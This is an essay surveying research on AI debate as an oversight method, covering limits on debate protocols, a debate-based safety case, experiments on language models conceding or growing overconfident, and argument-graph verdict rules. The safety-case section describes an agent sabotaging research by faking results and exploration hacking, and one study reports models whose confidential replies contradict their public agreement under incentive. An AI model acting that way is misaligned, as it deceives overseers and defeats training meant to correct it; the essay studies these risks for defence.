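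In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate depends on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a single system can prove its answer to a judge if the answer would stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgments changed. Their judge also relies on spot checks, but their condition gives every judgment equal weight. A judge who picked one of the 99 studies at random would have a 17% chance (17/99) of finding a wrong mark, while Bob has a 26% chance because he picks only from the 66 that Alice relies on. Neither result covers everything the other does, because Chen and colleagues need a full description of the computation in advance, while Alice can come up with her sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

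### Why nobody can do much better with a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on all protocols that treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that a protocol can obtain a verdict on a particular question but cannot inspect how people reach it. If every split in an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable check needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ. The limit applies even if the checker can see every branch of the argument and has help from an honest Bob.

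The proof imagines a checker that asks for m judgments. High sensitivity means that many different sets of final sub-claims could each reverse the answer, and the checker cannot watch them all. At least one such set exists that the checker looks into with probability no higher than m/ρᵈ. Now suppose the judge's verdicts on that set were all the opposite. The correct answer to the original question would change, but the checker would usually see nothing different and give the same answer as before. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both situations, it needs

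m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% chance of error, this is at least 63 judgments. The protocol's 293 runs are within a factor of five of that, and the ratio does not grow as the argument gets deeper. The proof assumes that no two branches end in the same question, because otherwise one judgment could settle several branches.

Both Bob's predictions of human judgment and the judge's verdicts count toward the limit. A doubly-efficient debate about the same 970,299 branches would need only one verdict from the judge, but the debaters would have to work through every branch. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures how many bits of the transcript a judge has to read.

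To get past the limit, a designer would have to use some knowledge of how the judge decides. Theorists can check ordinary computations with much less work because they can read the program's code, but nobody can read the code for human judgment. Chen and colleagues need only one query in the special case where the answers follow a simple algebraic formula. A database can be put into that form, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a person's opinions. Li and colleagues' recipe doesn't use Bob's knowledge, though he can presumably solve the same problems as Alice, and they also wonder whether a protocol could make better use of him.

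### When a true claim loses

Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the assumption, and Alice says so. Her claim and all her marks are true, but with a limit of 4 she loses.

Alice would not have to retract anything under the closing rule of pragma-dialectics, since Bob has not questioned any of the studies, and she would be the current winner under Prakken's status rule. The sensitivity rule is closer to a demanding standard of proof, because Alice carries the burden of persuasion and has to meet it by a clear margin. As with Anna's loan, a user should conclude from Alice's loss only that this argument has not established her claim.

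A player who retracts a premise in an argument game can offer a better argument, but Alice cannot do so during a run. She must choose a sturdier argument before the debate starts, perhaps by finding more studies. In return, the rule avoids some familiar problems with duties to concede. Anyone can check Bob's complaint from Alice's marks and the agreed rule, without knowing what either debater believes. The fixed number of rounds also prevents Bob from stalling by asking "why?" These are only similarities, as Li and colleagues cite no work on argument games and took their measure of sensitivity from complexity theory.

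The limit also blocks the liar in the RSA-2048 case. The statement "no range contains a factor" is true only if every sub-claim is true, so its sensitivity equals the number of ranges. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, Alice can at best narrow the search to one sixty-fourth of the numbers, which is still far too many for a judge to check.

Honest arguments have the same problem if every step has to be right. If Alice presents all 1,024 steps of a proof in one round, the sensitivity is 1,024. If she repeatedly splits the proof in half instead, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but she needs ten rounds. The chance of catching one wrong step is then 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the debate takes about as many judgments as reading the whole proof.

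Barnes made a related objection in the comments on the 2025 protocol. She admired the proof but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In 2020 she had described the difficulty of telling certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol does not resolve this because it rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters supply proofs a computer can check, and keep debate for the less precise sub-claims. That seems sensible where such proofs are possible. But the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate opens with legal contracts, in which misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A contract may depend on every clause being sound, and no proof checker can confirm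 that a clause means what the client intended.

### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee for true claims requires Alice to find a split with low sensitivity in every round and to know the answer to each sub-claim. Nobody knows how many important questions allow this. Brown-Cohen and Irving, using the earlier definition of stability, reported in 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They add that someone must then have reason to believe the evidence is independent. If all 66 of Alice's studies used the same faulty data and the judge didn't know, every check would confirm her claim.

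The agreed rule has to be right too. If most published studies in a field are careful but mistaken, a debate about how many studies support a claim will not reveal whether it is true.

Above all, the proof treats the judge's verdict on the final sub-claim as correct by definition. With the figures above, an honest Alice has to win all 293 runs. If the judge were wrong about 1% of the final sub-claims, she would have about a 5% chance of doing so. The designer couldn't solve this by allowing a few losses, because a liar might lose as few as 1.6% of runs, which is hard to tell from 1%. Alice could avoid the losses by predicting the judge's mistakes and marking her sub-claims to match, but she would then be telling the judge what the judge already believes.

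Asking several people about each sub-claim would reduce random mistakes, but not a bias they share. When a reader of the 2025 post raised this problem, Irving agreed that systematic bias could make the full argument wrong before the debaters had chosen any path through it. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

### From a theorem to a safety case

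A developer would also need to show that the guarantee makes a particular system safe to use. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe where it will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one that relies on prover-estimator debate. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

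| Claim in the safety case | Main support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the models are not avoiding successful strategies |
| At their best play, the answers are mostly correct | A theorem about the debate protocol | Stable arguments for the relevant questions, and reliable human judgments |
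| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Debates and training continue during use | Evidence that training keeps up with changes in the agent's behaviour |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and repeated checks of each paper | Evidence about how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The theorem supports only part of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate with an imaginary process in which the debaters set out every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. A theorem can show that a debate along one path gives nearly the same answers as this process with far less work, but not that the full process would reach the truth. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different sub-claims,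 as with the iceberg, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

For the first claim, the main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. They list several ideas, such as training Bob further while holding Alice fixed to see whether her rewards fall, but say that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably.

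The fourth claim is needed because the theorem allows some errors, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each could be the most harmful one possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session with a 1% error rate, about ten will be bad. The company then has to show that sabotage would require many more than ten bad actions, and that the agent cannot spread it over several sessions. As a further precaution, a version of the model debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

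The 2026 protocol would strengthen the second claim because its guarantee covers each question, not just the average. It would not strengthen the last two claims, and its only contribution to the first is a strategy that may be easier to learn. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2025 that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They gave small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) questions about long passages of text and used stronger models to check the final sub-claims. The models did not learn to play well. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. In one transcript, her sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave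 nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and say that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their evidence is inconclusive, since they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards among the study's limitations. Alice's splits did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment is not evidence against the proof. But it shows that a developer cannot assume training will reach the honest equilibrium. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed to learn even without them.

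## Do language models concede when the rules say they should?

Recent experiments have found some language models that give way to opponents who are wrong and others that grow more confident whatever their opponents say. Yet a pure persuasion dialogue seems easier than the demanding game of probabilities that Guan and Hou's models had to learn, since a debater who has lost the argument only has to notice this and concede.

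### A debate platform built on Prakken's rules

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Jordan Robinson and colleagues describe PERSUASIO, a platform that applies the dialogue system in Prakken's 2006 review to debates in ordinary English. The debaters write freely, and a language model labels each sentence as one of Prakken's five moves or as a neutral question. Further prompts update each side's commitments. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's initial claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

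All 192 debates concerned government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, and each debater had to argue from the left or the right. The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model was used in three configurations. In the simplest, the model wrote its reply from a single prompt. In the second, it used separate prompts to draft sentences for each move the rules allowed and pick the most persuasive. The third added examples from a database of political arguments. Models debated each other 144 times, people debated models 36 times, and people debated each other 12 times.

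Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters in two ways. The formal ranking used wins and losses, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. The other ranking used the judgements of crowd workers, who read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

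| Debater | Place in the crowd's ranking | Place under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with database examples | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with database examples | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, single prompt | 8 | 2 |
| The person the crowd ranked highest | 10 | 20 |
| The person with the best formal record | 15 | 1 |
| The person the crowd ranked lowest | 22 | 10 |

The nine model configurations took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking, but a person came first under the formal rules. People held six of the top ten formal places according to the paper's text, but five according to its table. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are fluent but do not reliably argue soundly.

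But the students also filled all of the bottom eight places in the formal ranking. The average place was 8 for the model configurations and about 14 for the students. The models lost some of their lead under the formal rules, but they still did better on average.

### Did the losers argue badly or give in easily?

As in other pure persuasion dialogues, a debater in PERSUASIO who never concedes or retracts cannot lose. The formal ranking may therefore measure debaters' willingness to give in more than the quality of their arguments.

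Each model also decided for itself whether it had conceded. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people in a debate recognise for themselves when their position has failed. They acknowledge that some models may concede too readily and others too reluctantly, which would distort the ranking. The prompts may have made models more reluctant, since they listed concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves.

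GPT-4o labelled the human debaters' moves. On a test set of 60 sentences, it scored about 0.6 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Many of its errors confused challenges with neutral questions, which cannot end a debate, but it scored only about 0.75 even with those two categories excluded. A person who says "I accept that hospitals need money" has made a small concession, and the system must not mistake it for conceding the debate. A separate prompt checks whether a concession covers the opponent's initial claim, but a language model makes that judgement too.

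Many of the 231 possible pairs among the 22 debaters also never met, and the students averaged fewer than five debates each. The single-prompt version of Mistral Medium came second without ever debating a person. Robinson and colleagues tested only one topic, and some students said they were unsure what separates left from right. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The study shows that seeming persuasive differs from winning under these rules, but not that the winners reasoned better.

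### Can a model follow the rules without understanding the argument?

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, an educational dialogue game derived from Mackenzie's DC. In early tests, the model sometimes challenged every statement the user made, which resembled Prakken's filibustering, although the model had not been trained to win. The original rules also proved "insufficient for concession", so De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding.

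They then collected 51 debates. People debated the model with the DE rules in 28 of them and ChatGPT without the rules in 10, while two models with the rules debated each other in the other 13. Participants rated the model with the rules as more persuasive, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.1 for ChatGPT. Ten of the 28 people who faced it conceded, compared with one of the ten who faced ChatGPT. But only 11% of its opponents said they had changed their position, so most of those who conceded apparently had not been convinced. De Wynter and Yuan link the concessions to people dropping out of the conversation. They are inconsistent about how often annotators named the human as the winner against the model with the rules, giving 44% in one passage and 29% in another.

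To test the models' comprehension, the study had five professional annotators and four other models assess the arguments in the transcripts, recording, for example, whether a speaker had given relevant reasons and answered any counterarguments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86, while the best average agreement between a model and the annotators was 0.3. The models often reported that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some. They were also less consistent, choosing a winner that matched their own scores 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

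De Wynter and Yuan infer that a debater can persuade people without understanding the debate. Their evidence is indirect, because the models that labelled the transcripts were not the ones that had debated. A model might also follow an argument well but apply a scoring guide badly. The annotators had an advantage because the researchers had revised the guide after a trial round with them. The result still matters for any duty to concede, because a debater who must know when to concede has to recognise whether the opponent has supported a premise or answered an objection. The four models were poor at judging this.

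### Giving way to a wrong opponent

Most research on premature agreement concerns groups of models that share answers and try to improve them, with no judge. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". After a model answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B then adopted the wrong answer in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%.

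Ni and Zou also looked inside the models for the unstated step, here Spain. They decoded the models' internal activity into words and checked whether "Spain" appeared among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated country. In the Qwen and Gemma models, it did even when the model was about to say "Rome". Llama showed almost no such trace until the researchers hid its earlier answer. So a model can adopt an opponent's answer while still representing the premise behind its own. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief, which seems right, since a model can represent Spain without judging that Madrid is the correct answer.

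A single scripted participant changed the answer in at most 10% of cases, so two-party debates may be less vulnerable to this kind of pressure. But an incentive to agree can affect even a pair. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a research manuscript. At each turn, a model gave one public reply and one that it was told would stay confidential. With no added pressure, the two replies took different sides in about 3% of cases. When one speaker had something to gain from agreeing, such as support for a future grant, its replies took different sides in about 40%. The rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, at least 60% for GPT-5.4 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An observer who saw only the public exchange would often have recorded an agreement that the model contradicted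 in its confidential reply, though the confidential reply is not necessarily the more sincere one.

Models may also concede before they write any reasoning. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared groups of three debating models with models that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. When a model had changed its answer, they went back to the point before it wrote any reasoning and made it answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer already matched the new answer in 65% of the changes made in debate, but in only 22% of those made alone. The corresponding figures were 52% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B.

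A quick change of answer can be reasonable, because a good argument can persuade a reader at once. Batra and colleagues found that the reasoning in other models' messages had more influence than the answers alone. But a model's written explanation for conceding may not be what led it to concede. Debate also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with solo reflection, although it was slightly more accurate than a simple vote. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that, of 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 469 (24%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer by the third round.

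Models sometimes express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models from the GPT-5.6 family and two open-weight models discussed 50 opinion questions. When told to be friendly, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. When told to be hostile, they did so in 10% to 19%. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had chosen at the start. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the study does not show whether the models should have changed theirs. It does suggest that software that detects concessions from the wording of a reply could wrongly count polite agreement as a concession.

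### Growing more confident under attack

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) studied the opposite failure. Ten models held 60 debates on policy motions, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%.

| Setting | Average estimate after the first speech | Average estimate after the last speech |
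|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Debaters told to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their own chance of winning at 75% or more by the end. Human college debaters are also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65% in an earlier study, but their estimates varied far more.

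Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably establish who had lost, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts, so they cannot show that the losers in particular grew more confident. But if each debate had one loser, the losers' final confidence must have averaged at least about 67%, because the overall average was 83.3% and no winner could be more than 100% confident. The models were estimating their chance of winning, not the chance that their position was true, and they made their last estimate before seeing the opponent's final speech.

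A language model can hold on to its first answer too firmly and still lose too much confidence when contradicted. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it another model's answer and that model's stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when they hid that choice. But when the other model disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell more than it should have.

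Bayes' rule gives the right size for such a change. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The model's confidence in b should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice more weight than this standard allows, and they report the same combination of faults in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

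Ni and Zou found an even larger effect of visibility in Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8% of the time when its earlier answer was in view and 89% when it was hidden. PERSUASIO includes the record of commitments in its prompts, which may also make some models less willing to concede, whatever the merits of the case. Nobody appears to have tested this in a formal argument game.

Researchers trace both failures partly to training on human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) says this training discourages dissent, and Prasad and Nguyen cite evidence that it makes models overconfident.

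### What would each failure do to a protocol?

Suppose half of all claims are true and a claim succeeds only if the opponent concedes it. The invented figures below show how the two failures differ.

| Opponent | Concedes a true claim | Concedes a false claim | Debates that end in a concession | Chance that a conceded claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 95% |
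| Gives way too easily | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Hardly ever gives way | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 91% |

An opponent that concedes too easily settles most debates, but a user learns little from the result. A stubborn opponent leaves nearly every debate undecided, although its rare concessions are informative. The worst case is when these two debate each other, because the stubborn one wins whether or not its claim is true. Rewarding debaters for winning would probably make this worse, because it would train them not to concede.

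Experiments with a judge often rule out concession. The prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) forbids debaters to "concede or abandon" their stance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues made debaters keep to reasoning that fitted their assigned side, fearing that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position. Such rules give the judge two sides to compare, but they also remove any information that a voluntary concession could have provided.

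Another option is to have a third model rule on the exchanges. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) proposes a system in which each debater keeps a graph of its claims and their support, and an adjudicator evaluates the arguments. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support, so when a debater loses a premise, every conclusion that rests on it weakens too, even if the debater doesn't admit defeat. The outcome then depends on the adjudicator, and Giovannelli and Kent found that its logical and ethical settings largely determined the direction a debate took.

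Researchers could use Prakken's status rule to check PERSUASIO without such settings. They would first have to work out which move each reply in the existing transcripts answers. They could then apply the rule to see whether the debaters who conceded were losing at the time.

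## Can the verdict be computed from the arguments instead of left to a judge?

In Prakken's games, players state which earlier move each reply answers, so anyone can work out the current winner from the transcript. Writers of ordinary prose rarely say which argument they are answering, so researchers use language models to turn a text into an argument graph and then apply a fixed rule to the graph to get a verdict.

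### From a text to a verdict

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe four stages that such systems share.

1. Build the graph. A language model finds the arguments in a text, or writes its own for and against a claim. It then decides which arguments attack or support which.
2. Assess the arguments. A model usually gives each one a starting strength between 0 and 1. Some methods start them all at the same value, or only rank conflicting arguments by credibility.
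3. Apply a fixed rule. The rule calculates a final strength for each argument, or determines which arguments to accept.
4. Read off the verdict. Many systems call a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5. Others pass the results to a language model, which decides.

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can find the links between arguments. For each pair of arguments, a model gives probabilities for "attack", "support" and "unrelated". The system records an attack only if the probability of "attack" exceeds the other two combined by a set margin. The excess becomes the strength of the link.

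### A rule that works by degrees

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a graded rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into one number:

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ).

It combines the supporters into vₛ in the same way, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. If the argument's starting strength is v₀, its final strength is

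- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the support is at least as strong as the attack
- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attack is stronger.

Suppose the claim that Paul's car is safe starts at a neutral 0.5. The argument that the car has an airbag supports the claim with strength 0.6, and the argument that its top speed is very high attacks it with strength 0.8. The attack is stronger, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, and the verdict is "false".

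Grounded semantics, which accepts or rejects arguments outright, would reject the claim because no argument counters the point about speed. The argument about the airbag would make no difference, and the strength of the attack would not matter once it counted as a defeat. Under DF-QuAD, by contrast, an attack of strength 0.1 would leave the claim at 0.75.

The two kinds of rule also treat a rebutted objection differently. Suppose the airbag argument starts with a strength of 0.6, the newspaper reports with 0.7, and Paul's point that newspapers are unreliable with 0.8. The reports attack the airbag argument, and Paul's point attacks the reports. Grounded semantics fully restores the airbag argument. Under DF-QuAD, the reports keep a strength of 0.14, which lowers the airbag argument to about 0.52.

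The choice of graded rule can decide the verdict too. Another common rule, quadratic energy, adds strengths instead of combining them by multiplication. If a neutral claim has one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strength 0.5 each, the claim scores 0.525 under DF-QuAD and 0.48 under quadratic energy. With a threshold of 0.5, it is true under DF-QuAD and false under quadratic energy.

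### How one wrong link changes the result

A verdict can also change if the model makes a single mistake in the graph. The table applies DF-QuAD to the example of the car's airbag and top speed.

| What the model does | Final strength of the speed argument | Final strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the correct graph | 0.80 | 0.40 | False |
| Misses the attack from the speed argument | 0.80 | 0.80 | True |
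| Invents an attack by the airbag argument on the speed argument | 0.32 | 0.64 | True |
| Counts a rewording of the airbag argument as a second supporter | 0.80 | 0.52 | True |

Han and colleagues give a real example from a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Their system had to predict whether the side in favour had gained more audience support, which it had. The claim's final score was 0.526, so the prediction was correct. Without the links from two rebuttals, the score would have been 0.492 and the prediction would have been wrong.

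Language models make many mistakes when they build graphs from raw text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), the system's F1 score for finding which arguments are linked was 21 out of 100 on one dataset when it started from raw text, and 52 when it started from arguments that people had marked. On another dataset, the scores were 0.4 and 23. The main difficulty was finding where each argument begins and ends.

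Models do better when they only have to label arguments that somebody has already picked out. In *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), a model scored 81 on the same scale at sorting pairs from short texts into support, attack and neutral. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 labelled sentences on eight controversial topics as for, against or no argument, and was right 78.0% of the time. On another collection, where the only options were for and against, it was right 91.9% of the time. The models in that study had trouble recognising implicit criticism, so a system might miss an attack that a debater only hints at.

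### Can a second model check the graph?

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether a language model can catch faulty graphs. They took 112 short texts with human-made graphs and inserted one defect at a time, such as a duplicate label, a link to a missing argument or a circle of arguments that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times. It caught between 93% and 100% of the defects on all three attempts, depending on the type of defect.

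But the model also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its answer changed on 6.2% of the correct graphs when the same check was repeated. An ordinary program caught every defect and raised no false alarms, which was guaranteed because these defects break exact rules. It took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

These defects don't include missed or invented attacks, which the program would let through because a graph with either mistake can still be well formed. Bąba and Chudziak say that systems like Freedman and colleagues' never check the starting strengths, or whether each link should be an attack or a support. They would have a language model check these and leave the hardest cases to people. Their results give reason for caution, since the model sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports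 it.

They also propose flagging any graph whose main claim fails under grounded semantics, but they have not tested this. The check makes sense for an essay, whose author presumably meant to support the main claim, but in a debate the main claim may fail because its side lost.

### Do computed verdicts beat asking a model directly?

In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, computed verdicts were about as accurate as direct answers. A language model wrote one argument for a claim and one against, then rated both, and DF-QuAD computed a verdict from the ratings. On 500 claims designed to catch common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time with this method and 78% when asked directly. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time with the method and 85% when asked directly.

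In these results, each claim's starting strength was the model's own confidence in it. When claims started at 0.5 instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical claims fell to 74%. Much of the method's accuracy therefore came from the model's confidence in the claim, which the arguments only adjusted.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence in November 2026, using newer models. They took 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of human debates and removed any text that gave away the outcome. The questions included whether an online reply had changed somebody's mind, whether a petitioner had won in the US Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors had decided to do with an article.

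In the Qnt-Arg method, a language model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view. It rates the arguments and the links between them separately, and DF-QuAD combines the ratings. The claim's starting strength comes from a "decision model", which scores a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Method | Accuracy on the debate questions |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method, claim starts at 0.5 | 64.6% |
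| Language model answers directly | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Language model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and decides | 75.1% |
| Decision model answers directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at the decision model's score | 78.4% |

The full method beat the decision model alone by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions. It helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. When that confidence was at least 80%, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of the model's errors but introduced 33 new ones. On the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote among five direct answers scored 83.6%, compared with 81.0% for Qnt-Arg.

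The best evidence for a fixed rule is that it was 3.3 points more accurate than the language model that read the same graph, including the ratings and the decision model's score. This suggests that models do not weigh a large set of arguments as well as a formula does. But the questions were about what courts, editors and audiences decided, not about who was right.

Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking with evidence from the web, where the labels do concern truth. Their second method, Qlt-Arg, leaves the final answer to a language model instead of computing it. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and grounded semantics determines which to accept. The model receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted items, and then answers.

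One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body text of the same report said vomiting had caused the tear. The body text had the higher credibility score, so it defeated the headline, and the model correctly answered "no". Without the scores and the list, it had answered "yes".

The table gives accuracy on three datasets when each system received the ten highest-ranked pieces of evidence. ArgRAG is an earlier method that computes the verdict with quadratic energy.

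| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Language model reads the evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model reads the evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only when grounded semantics rejects something | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

The computed verdicts were the least accurate on all three datasets. Qlt-Arg's gains were small, partly because grounded semantics accepted every piece of evidence in 73% to 94% of cases, which gave the model no useful information. On CONFACT, the list of accepted evidence helped only when combined with the credibility scores, and on its own it lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%.

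### Do models weigh arguments as a formal rule does?

A judge might not need a formula if language models already weighed arguments in much the same way. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using the jury debates in the play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 short debates from an online collection. Four models ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared these rankings with those that QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD, computed from a graph drawn up by people, which the models did not see. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

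With a plain request, the average correlation was only 0.11 on both sets. With three worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, it rose to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play. Several other things affected the match:

- Length: with the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act of the play with 11 arguments but 0.33 for the act with 39.
- Order: when the researchers shuffled the short debates without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34.
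- Wording: with a plain request, the models matched the rule better on the shortest arguments than on longer ones. The best prompt largely removed this difference.
- Size: larger Llama models did better than smaller ones.

The models' rankings came closest to QuAD's with the prompts that also helped them reconstruct the graph. All four models are now old, so current ones may do better. A low correlation also does not prove that a model judged badly. QuAD gave every argument the same starting score of 0.5, so a model that marked down an argument for citing bad evidence would have moved away from QuAD's ranking.

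Fixed rules make different models agree more. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) had six models rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. The average correlation between two models' rankings was just over 0.3. It rose to about 0.62 when the models only scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others and a formula computed the ranking from those scores. In one debate, five models had ranked the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th, but the formula ranked it first or second with any of the six models' scores.

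Agreement doesn't show that the formula is accurate, though. On 5,717 online debates in which people had voted for a winner, the formula picked the winning side 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. An older and much smaller model scored the attacks in that test, which may explain part of the failure. Misra and colleagues say that their rule measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not whether it is true or persuasive.

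### What is left for a judge to decide

The strongest case for computing the verdict is that people can inspect and correct it. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, their system wrongly called a claim false because of an attack with strength 0.9. A user who notices that the attack relies on a fallacy can lower its strength to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. They also prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. A user who objects to a language model's written verdict has no such guarantee. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) notes that such corrections apply to only one answer, and aims to let people correct a reusable set of arguments instead.

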